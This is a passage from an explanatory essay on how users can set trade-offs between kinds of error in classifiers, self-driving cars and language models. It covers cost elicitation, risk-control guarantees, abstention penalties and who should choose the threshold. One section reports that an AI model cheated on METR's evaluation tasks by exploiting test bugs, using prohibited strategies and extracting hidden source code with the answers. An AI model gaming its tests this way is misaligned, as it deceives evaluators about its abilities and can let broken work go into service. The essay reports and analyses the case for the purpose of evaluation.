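The program stops when the range is no wider than 0.05 and takes the midpoint, 0.203. This corresponds to a ratio of 3.9, close to her true ratio of 4. She has answered 20 questions and seen only the errors each threshold produces. Halving the range again would take four more questions. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can make the number of questions grow more slowly than this as the required precision increases.

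The program never returns to a range it has discarded, so later answers may not correct an early mistake. If the user wrongly prefers 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round, the program keeps the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Even if she answers every later question correctly, the program ends at 0.266, a ratio of 2.8. If her mistake comes in the last round, where she prefers 0.188 to 0.203, the estimated ratio only changes from 3.9 to 4.3.

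Hiranandani and colleagues' guarantee covers only mistakes between options that the user considers nearly equal. If she may pick the worse of two classifiers whenever they differ by less than ε on her scale, the error in the recovered weights grows with the square root of ε, because the score is almost flat near the best threshold. For example, if a detector's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving the threshold a distance d from hers lowers the score by d²/2. A user whose best threshold is 0.2 and who can't notice differences below 0.005 will find any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 equally good, and these thresholds correspond to ratios from 9 down to 2.3. An error of this size hardly matters for the detector she is judging, but it may matter if engineers use the ratio for a different detector or in another city.

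Ali and colleagues tried the method on ten people, using classifiers that diagnose breast cancer. After the search, each person compared 15 random pairs of classifiers, and the recovered costs predicted 91 per cent of these choices on average. The costs implied that a missed cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, and for six people the ratio was between 6 and 7. All ten knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing classifiers was easier than stating a cost.

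This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study did not compare the method with any other, and a cruder rule, such as always preferring the classifier with fewer missed cancers, might also have predicted many of the choices. Five of the participants reported no knowledge of healthcare and only two reported some. Participants knew only how many errors of each kind there were, and several said that a description of the consequences would have helped.

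The design also suits moderate ratios better than extreme ones. With the same stopping rule, users with ratios of 99 and 999 would both get an estimate of 63, because both thresholds lie in the lowest range that the program distinguishes. The display also shows errors per 100 cases, so the earlier detectors A and B, which missed 20 and 2 pedestrians in 10,000 situations, would both show zero misses after rounding. Participants asked to see the share of actual cancers that each classifier found. The equivalent measure for pedestrians would distinguish A from B, since A detected 80 per cent of them and B detected 98 per cent.

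### Setting a limit on a harm

A user may want the car to miss at most 2 per cent of pedestrians, rather than to exchange misses for false alarms at a fixed rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn such a limit into a setting with a mathematical guarantee.

The engineer needs n calibration cases, which are labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on. If α is the tolerated average loss and B is the largest possible loss, the method chooses the least cautious setting for which

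[n/(n + 1)] × (average loss on the calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For pedestrians, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, so the condition becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the detector will miss the next pedestrian. With 500 calibration pedestrians and a limit of 2 per cent, the engineer lowers the threshold until the detector misses no more than 9. With 49, the detector can't miss any, and with fewer than 49 the method defaults to its most cautious setting, braking every time.

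The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. It doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, which is a big advantage over a threshold calculated from costs. It does require three other things:

- The new case and the calibration cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same roads satisfy this.
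- The loss must have a maximum, and the most cautious setting must keep it within the limit.
- A more cautious setting must never increase the loss. Lowering a threshold can't cause a miss, so this holds for missed pedestrians.

The word "expected" refers to an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10 per cent on the average share of each growth that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this average had a mean of 9.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10 per cent in many of the splits. The limit also applies to the average over images, so a model can meet it by missing a tenth of every growth or by missing one growth in ten completely.

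A user who wants more certainty can use a Seldonian algorithm, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user defines the harm, its limit and the highest acceptable probability of the algorithm returning a model that breaks the limit. The algorithm uses some of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to test it. If the test can't establish that the candidate is safe enough, the algorithm returns no solution. Demonstrations included predicting students' grades fairly for men and women, and adjusting insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes.

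The extra certainty makes the test stricter. If the user wants to be 95 per cent sure that the miss rate is at most 2 per cent, an exact binomial calculation allows the detector to miss only 4 of 500 test pedestrians, compared with 9 under conformal risk control. Even a detector that misses nobody must be tested on at least 149 pedestrians to pass. If the limit were one miss in 10,000, it would have to be tested on about 30,000, so the very low miss rates that people expect of a safe car are hard to guarantee.

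### When the roads change

Both methods depend on future cases resembling the calibration data. Suppose a tenth of the pedestrians in a new city are wheelchair users, and the calibration images included none. If the detector misses all of them and 2 per cent of everyone else, its miss rate is about 12 per cent, six times the 2 per cent limit, and nobody could detect the problem from the calibration images.

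Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a bound for such changes. It adds to α the distance between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's, summed over all the calibration cases. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With 500 calibration cases and a distance of 0.001 for each, the bound rises from 2 to 52 per cent. This is far too pessimistic if the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, because the setting then doesn't depend on the new case and the expected miss rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the detector moves from daytime to night-time roads, the two distributions may hardly overlap, and neither calculation then gives a useful limit on the miss rate.

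If engineers know how the mix of cases will change, they can reweight the calibration data. Suppose 10 per cent of pedestrians in the calibration data appear at night, compared with 40 per cent in the new city. Each night-time case then gets a weight of 4 and each daytime case 0.67. Reweighting works only for kinds of case already in the data, so it wouldn't help with the wheelchair users.

Users can also set several limits, such as one for children and one for adults. The method calculates a setting for each limit and uses the most cautious one, which protects a group whose errors would be hidden in an overall average. However, it needs enough calibration cases from every group, and adjusting the setting in the same direction must be more cautious for every limit.

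### Limits that don't always tighten

Some limits are more complicated than a limit on misses. For example, a user might want no more than 30 per cent of a car's hard stops to be false alarms. Raising the threshold removes both false alarms and justified stops, so the percentage can go up or down. With the ordinary method, losses like this can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

One solution is to replace each case's loss at a given setting with the highest loss it reaches at that setting or any stricter one. The original guarantee then holds, but the method may be much too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that applying the same replacement to the average loss, rather than to each case's loss, gives a lower curve.

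Two cases illustrate the difference. Suppose one has losses of 0 and 0.2 at two successive settings, and the other has losses of 0.2 and 0. The average is 0.1 at both settings. Replacing the losses case by case raises the average at the first setting to 0.2, while working with the average directly leaves it at 0.1. But *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* also notes that the second approach, which is less cautious, omits the correction for a finite number of cases, and that Angelopoulos and colleagues had proved only that it works as the number of cases grows without limit.

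Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, bases the guarantee on stability instead. If removing any one calibration case would barely change the results, the chosen setting should work almost as well on a new case. One application is a classifier that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. The user limits the error rate among the answers. The guarantee then includes an allowance for extra errors of

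2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K/(n + 1)

per case, where K is the average, over possible datasets, of the furthest that removing one case can move the threshold in the ranking of cases by confidence. With a 5 per cent limit, 1,000 calibration cases and K = 5, this comes to about 9.5 extra errors per 1,000 new cases. If the system answers 800 of those cases, the user should expect at most about 50 errors instead of 40. K is usually small when a model's confident answers are more often right than its hesitant ones, and engineers can estimate it by resampling their data.

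### Do people use simple sliders well?

A slider is the easiest control to use, because the user only has to move it until she likes the result. It can control a decision threshold or the training itself. *Interactive machine learning via a GPU-accelerated Toolkit* (Jiang and Canny, 2017) describes software that lets an analyst change the weights of several losses while a model trains and watch a graph of each loss. When the software sorts pictures of handwritten digits into clusters, for example, the analyst can ask for clusters of more equal size. Jiang and Canny argue that applying such requirements during training gives better results than imposing them on a finished model. However, the result may depend on when the analyst moved each slider, so two people who finish with identical settings may have different models.

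A slider's scale also affects how precisely a user can set it. If it runs evenly from a threshold of 0 to a threshold of 1, every cost ratio above 99 lies in the first hundredth of its length. A slider marked with cost ratios of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, which correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.25, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01, would give a cautious user much finer control.

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett compared people's reactions to two versions of an assistant that looks for meeting requests in emails. Both were 50 per cent accurate, but one avoided false positives and the other avoided false negatives. People considered the second more accurate and were more willing to accept it, perhaps because ignoring a needless suggestion is easier than finding a request that the assistant missed. The researchers also tested ways of preparing people for the assistant's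 mistakes, including a slider that adjusted how readily it detected meetings, and reported that these could increase acceptance.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them the forecasts of an imperfect statistical model. In one experiment, about a third of participants chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust the forecasts a little. In another, participants were about as willing to use the model when they could make only very small adjustments as when they could make larger ones.

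These experiments suggest that people like having some control, but give little evidence that they use it to get the errors they want. The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments adjusted individual forecasts and didn't set a trade-off between two kinds of error. The size of the adjustment also had little effect, which suggests that a slider could win people's acceptance while hardly changing what the system does. A better test would ask people to state their priorities, let them set a slider, and then measure whether the errors on new cases matched those priorities.

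### Information the model never learned

All four kinds of control choose among the results a model can produce. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 scenes at dusk, 30 of them with a pedestrian, the detector now gives each scene the correct probability of 0.03. Depending on the threshold, the car either brakes in every scene, with 970 false alarms, or misses all 30 people. Braking at random in some scenes would give a result between these two, but it would not distinguish the scenes with pedestrians any better.

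A ManiMatrix user could not ask for just one fewer miss in these scenes, because changing the threshold affects all 30 pedestrians at once. If elicitation showed that she considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake every time. It would also have to brake every time if she limited misses at dusk to 2 per cent. If she also wanted fewer than 500 false alarms, no threshold could meet both limits.

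Controls that retrain the model can sometimes do better. If the images contain a faint outline that the detector doesn't use, giving more weight to misses at dusk may train it to do so. But if the camera can't pick up a person in dark clothing, or the training data contain hardly any scenes at dusk, reweighting won't help much, and the engineers will need a better sensor or more data. A request that keeps failing can help them locate the problem, provided they first check that the control's search isn't at fault.

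## Stating the cost of errors to language models

A chatbot that doesn't know the answer to a question can guess or say so. Most tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". But someone who asks about the dose of a medicine may find a confident wrong answer far worse than no answer.

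*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why models still produce hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its grading instructions could still score it below an answer with factual errors.

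A follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns give the average score per question when an error costs 0, 1 or 3 points:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
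| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.46 |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini gives about 5 more right answers than GPT-5-mini, so its accuracy is higher, but it also gives about 56 more wrong ones. GPT-5-mini is therefore better for anyone who thinks avoiding an error is worth more than a twelfth of a right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, both models score lower than a model that never answers.

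### A penalty that sets a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

An answer's expected score is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3, so an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70 per cent chance is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.) A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. A target of zero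 gives no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

This is the same decision threshold as the one from the cost matrix, with a wrong answer as the false positive and a withheld right answer as the false negative. A test can instead give t points for abstaining and none for an error. Subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores above, so the best strategy is the same.

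Some school exams have long deducted points for errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question and including such penalties in the tests that developers already compete on. If a test doesn't state its penalty, the model has to guess how cautious to be. A model that answers whenever it is more than half sure does well when the penalty is 1 point, but when the penalty is 9 points, each answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right loses 3 points on average. A model that is given the penalty could do well in both cases. It can't work out the penalty from general instructions such as OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits any penalty above zero, and so any confidence threshold t between 0 and 1.

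### How leading models respond

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA with t set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. These are the average scores when an error costs 1 point:

| | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with safeguard |
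|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and all four abstained more as t rose. But they didn't abstain enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

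Judging the safeguard by accuracy alone could mislead a developer into rejecting it. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28 to 9 per cent of questions, but it also cut accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent. When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty, including zero. The gain at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

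Other experiments find that models respond weakly or inconsistently. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions with four options and stated the points for answering correctly, answering incorrectly and refusing. In two of the scoring schemes, a right answer earned 1 point and an error lost 8 or 4. If refusing scores zero, a model should refuse when its confidence is below 89 per cent under the 8-point penalty and below 80 per cent under the 4-point penalty. In the other two schemes, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and an error lost 1, which lowers the cut-offs to 20 and 11 per cent. A model should never refuse under these schemes, because even a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time.

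In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) reports that the leading models tested refused more often as the penalty for errors grew, but not in the way that would have earned the most points. They chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected score in separate steps. Moon also summarises two studies from 2026. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47 per cent of questions when the threshold was only 10 per cent. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, abstention hardly changed with the penalty, and scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves.

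### Abstaining because of the wording

A model can abstain more often without taking any notice of the penalty. Moon, an independent researcher, tested 12 versions of small open models, taken from three stages in the training of four models. Each version answered 500 factual questions with and without a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average percentage of questions on which they abstained:

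| | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the extra line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, which multiplies the penalty for an error by nine, slightly lowered abstention in both rows, so the extra line may not have made the models careful about errors.

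With the extra line, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. This can be only part of the explanation, because abstention without the line was low and still didn't rise. With the line, four other models abstained on 38 to 66 per cent of questions, and raising t added at most 3.4 percentage points.

Moon also checked individual questions. A model whose beliefs stay fixed should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5 per cent of questions on average, and one version did so on 40 per cent.

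These failures could arise because the models lack an accurate estimate of how likely they are to be right, or because they don't apply the threshold. To separate these causes, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. With a stated probability of 80 per cent, for example, a model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring t, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models reached 0.46 and 0.31. But when these larger models had to judge their own answers without a stated probability, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points, even with the extra line.

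The results from the 12 versions show that a tester has to vary the penalty, because a high abstention rate at one setting could come from the wording alone. They don't show that the best current models ignore penalties. The 12 versions have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have, and the frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as t rose.

### Training a model to follow the penalty

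Developers could include the penalty in training. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that a single model, trained with the penalty in its prompt, responded to it only weakly. Separate models, each trained with one fixed penalty, did better, and when the penalty was high they even beat a threshold applied outside the model. But a developer would need a new model for every penalty a user might choose.

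Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,276 questions, with targets that depended on the stated threshold, t. At t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the target was to answer only if the estimated probability of being right was higher than t. The trained model answered 31 per cent of test questions at t = 0.5 and none at t = 0.9. It should have answered more at t = 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, than at t = 0.5, but it answered only 17 per cent. At t = 0.75, asking it to keep its reply to a few words raised the share it answered from 1 per cent to at least 93 per cent.

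A version trained on four thresholds behaved more sensibly, answering 64 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75, although the request for brevity had a similar effect. The original method also worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose average score at the untrained threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088. Each result comes from a single training run, so they are only weak evidence that broader training could help.

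The alternative resembles ex post adjustment in classifiers. The model always answers, then judges in a separate prompt whether its answer is correct. Software uses questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability, and shows the user the answer only if the probability exceeds t. When Moon tried this on the 12 small versions, the software showed answers to 46 per cent of questions at t = 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9. The average score at t = 0.5 was 0.13 points higher than with the "I abstain" line, but the difference at 0.75 was too small to distinguish from chance.

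With the external threshold, the models always answer fewer questions as t rises, but they can still score worse than if they had never answered. This happened when the software learned its probabilities from one collection of questions and applied them to a less familiar one, where the models answered 29 per cent of questions at t = 0.75.

### Overconfidence and unnamed penalties

Even a model that applies the threshold correctly will do badly if its confidence is wrong. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure of answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time. With t = 0.75, it will give all of these answers and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

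Some training makes this worse. Moon compared the open models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that raters prefer. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, but their overconfidence grew by 9 percentage points on average. A single rescaling of the probabilities removed most of the distortion. That is encouraging for developers, but chatbot users usually can't rescale the probabilities because they can't see them.

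The other objection is that people don't know what penalty to state. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely give a confidence threshold, and the earlier breast-cancer experiment suggests that many would struggle to choose one. This matters less for a test, where Kalai and colleagues say the thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary or even random, because stating one is enough to make the grading objective. That seems right, but it doesn't tell a developer which threshold to use when someone asks an ordinary question.

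A single penalty also treats all errors as equally bad, but in one of the 2026 paper's examples, overstating how much weight a lift can carry is worse than a small mistake in material for students. With long answers, it is also unclear what the penalty should apply to. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 36 per cent. A model that applied a threshold of t = 0.75 to the whole biography would not write it, while one that applied the threshold to each claim would keep all 20. Most readers would probably want the biography, with a warning about any claim that was much less certain than the others.

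### What comparisons between answers leave out

Developers also train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, which set a balance between caution and helpfulness without anyone stating a penalty. In a common method, they first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

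They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose a chatbot has a 70 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and people compare its answer with "I don't know", which is worth 0. For the 60 per cent who think an error is as bad as a right answer is good, answering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. For the other 40 per cent, who think an error is nine times as bad, it is worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2. If everyone picks the reply worth more to them, the reward model will score the answer about 0.41 above "I don't know", because that difference reproduces the 60–40 split. A chatbot that simply maximises the score will therefore answer everybody, including the 40 per cent who would prefer "I don't know".

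The cautious minority is then worse off. If both kinds of people value a right answer equally, the group as a whole is worse off too, because the average value of answering is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.56. The comparisons recorded which reply each person preferred but not how strongly, and the reward model combined them into one score. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people wouldn't change the result.

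People may also reward a confident tone when they can't check the facts. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that training on human feedback rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

### Choosing the balance at the time of use

A developer can score helpfulness and caution separately and let the user or deployer choose the balance between them after training. During training, each prompt includes a weight w between 0 and 1, which changes from one example to the next, and the model learns to maximise w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × caution. The user or deployer can then set w. The self-driving program trained on a map of Tartu similarly gave each car a random weight for collisions.

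For example, suppose a direct answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution, and a hedged answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. The direct answer has the higher total when w, the weight on helpfulness, is above 0.625. If the developer doubles the scale of the caution scores, that threshold rises to 0.77, although nobody's priorities have changed. The weight therefore has no fixed meaning, and users need to see examples of what each setting does. A penalty stated in the prompt is also a preference weight, and models trained with one had weak results, so a control labelled "more cautious" might change the model's tone without reducing its errors.

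Deployers can also state their priorities in a written policy, which a safety classifier then applies. The classifier checks what a user asks, what a chatbot replies, or what an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) is about to do. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier whose default policy covers more than 80 types of risk. When using it, a deployer can narrow or widen the policy's rules, select a few of them, or write new ones. A pharmacy's chatbot could then permit questions about drug doses that a chatbot for children would block.

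When a deployer has many policies, the classifier first has to find those that apply. The system in *RePolicy* (2026) receives a full record of an agent's actions and a short description of each policy. It selects the policies that seem to apply, reads them in full, then gives its reasons and a verdict of safe or unsafe. Testing the two steps separately shows whether an error came from choosing the wrong policy or from misapplying the right one.

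*Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in a tree that people can edit. It judged safety correctly in 93.7 per cent of 7,033 test cases and took an average of 58 milliseconds, or 240 for the full process. When used to approve working agents' actions, it was faster than a language model doing the same job, but the agents completed fewer of their normal tasks.

As with the pedestrian detectors, accuracy doesn't measure the cost of the errors. If allowing a harmful action costs 99 and blocking a harmless one costs 1, the system's roughly 442 errors could have a total cost of about 442 to 44,000, depending on how many are of each kind. A written policy doesn't settle this trade-off either. A rule against deleting customer records specifies what the classifier should look for, but not whether it should stop an agent when there is a 10 per cent chance that a file contains such records, so the deployer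 still has to choose a threshold.

### When an agent cheats on the test

Scoring an agent also requires a decision about what counts as an error. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task prohibited. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

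The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model's attempts at the same tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an earlier evaluation put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore ranks either below that model or far above it, depending on how cheating is treated.

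METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The suite also has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer. Better tests would narrow the intervals, but METR would still have to decide how to score cheating. Counting it as failure makes sense for someone who needs work done within the rules. Someone worried about misuse may care more about what the model can achieve by any means, and counting cheating as success gives some idea of that, although finding an answer in a test's hidden files doesn't show that the model can do the work.

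A success rate can count cheating as success, count it as failure or leave it out, but none of these treatments scores cheating below an open failure. A user may consider cheating much worse, because software that only appears to work may go into service. Suppose one agent completes 60 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails openly on 20, while another completes 55 properly and fails openly on 45. The first agent has the higher success rate under all three treatments. But if a proper completion earns 1 point, an open failure earns 0 and cheating loses 3, the first agent scores 0 and the second 55. The second agent scores higher whenever the penalty for cheating is more than a quarter of a point.

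## Who may set the trade-off

Someone who tells a spam filter to let more messages through has to deal with the extra junk. But when a passenger tells a car to drive faster, people outside the car bear much of the added risk, while the passenger gets home sooner. It isn't obvious that the passenger's idea of risk should govern. Philosophers had a similar argument about scientists long before pedestrian detectors existed.

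### Accepting a claim means accepting a risk

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether it is probable enough to accept. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. He compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. In terms of the cost matrix, if wrongly accepting the first claim is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist should accept it only when its probability exceeds 99.9 per cent. For the buckles, the ratio might be 9, which gives a threshold of 90 per cent.

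One objection is that scientists can report the probability and let other people decide what to do. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this view in 1956, partly because one hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. Ex post adjustment takes the same approach, so the makers of a delivery robot and of a lorry could use the same calibrated detector and each choose their own threshold.

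Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which still involves a value judgement. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts the criticism of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Rudner's reply is partly persuasive for detectors because, as the earlier dusk example showed, the same error in a probability can be harmless at one threshold and dangerous at another. A developer who calls the probabilities accurate enough has therefore assumed something about how harmful errors would be. Publishing the calibration results would let others check that assumption and revise the developer's judgement.

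Values can also affect the evidence. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* traces the debate to several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s. In a 2000 paper, she argued that scientists also risk harmful errors when they classify ambiguous evidence. People who label training images take the same risk when they decide whether a blurred shape at the kerb is a pedestrian. A user who sees only the detector's output can't tell how they decided.

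Leaving the decision to others also requires that someone be available to make it. A car has only a fraction of a second to brake, so someone must choose the threshold for braking in advance.

### Who bears the cost of each error

Both kinds of spam filter error mostly harm the person using the filter. If she thinks losing a real message is 20 times as bad as seeing a junk one, the filter should hide only messages that are more than 95 per cent likely to be junk. Her neighbour, who thinks it is 3 times as bad, would choose a threshold of 75 per cent. Neither user has much reason to object to the other's setting, although a sender also loses something when a real message is hidden.

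Medical screening involves more people. The answers of the ten participants in the earlier breast-cancer experiment implied thresholds between about 3 and 36 per cent. A clinic that counted only its own costs, the earlier $1 million for every missed cancer and $1,200 for every false positive, would have a threshold of 0.12 per cent. It would call back a woman with a 1 per cent chance of cancer, who would not be called back under any of the participants' thresholds. An insurer that pays for follow-up tests but not for lawsuits might want a higher threshold than the clinic.

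The patient bears most of the physical harm from either error, and a clinician can ask her about it beforehand. With calibrated probabilities, the clinic could use a different threshold for each patient. But if follow-up appointments are scarce, one patient's choice of a low threshold makes another wait longer.

A pedestrian usually has no chance to state a preference. Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian causes a loss of 9 to the passenger, through shock, delay and damage to the car, and a loss of 90 to the pedestrian. A needless stop causes a loss of 1 to the passenger. If the passenger counts only her own losses, her car brakes when the chance of a pedestrian is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, whereas counting everyone's losses lowers the threshold to 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance, the passenger's car drives on, although the expected loss to everyone is 4.95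 from driving on and 0.95 from braking.

Considering only two people is a simplification. Knox and colleagues say a driving objective should serve the interests of many people, including passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians, nearby residents and society at large. They add that the right weights may differ between regions, and that they found no research on measuring how well an objective serves such a group.

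### A knob for the passenger

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, examine what would happen if passengers could use a knob to choose how a car acts when it can't avoid harming someone. The knob has three basic settings: altruistic, which puts other people first; egoistic, which puts the passengers first; and impartial, which counts everyone equally, for example by minimising the number of deaths.

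Real emergencies involve probabilities, so the proposal also has a continuous version. The passenger's life has a weight of x and another person's life 1 − x. The car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death and picks the action with the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and driving straight on has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.30 and driving on scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70 per cent, driving on scores 0.28 and the car drives on, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

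Extreme settings give disturbing results. With x at 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10 per cent risk of death. At 0.99, it would do so to spare the passenger a 2 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They want legislators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable, and say that a manufacturer whose knob permits illegal settings should share the liability.

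Their main argument for the knob is legal. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a serious danger they didn't cause. A driver who saves her own life at the cost of several pedestrians might have this defence, but a programmer who makes the same choice in advance probably wouldn't, because the programmer is in no danger. Letting the passenger choose might preserve the defence, though Contissa and colleagues question whether it would apply if the passenger's own risk was very small. The defence would exclude criminal liability, but the passenger might still have to pay compensation.

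The knob would also let people adapt to circumstances, such as having a child in the car, and might make them more willing to use self-driving cars. But these reasons for passengers to like the knob don't address the pedestrian's objection.

### Why individual choice could hurt everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for a mandatory common setting because they expect personal settings to produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody did.

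Suppose that each year 1,000 people in every million are passengers in an emergency and 1,000 are the pedestrians, and that everyone is equally likely to be either. Swerving kills the passenger in 10 per cent of cases, and driving on kills the pedestrian in 50 per cent. An impartial car swerves and a selfish one drives on. The table gives one person's yearly risk of death, per million:

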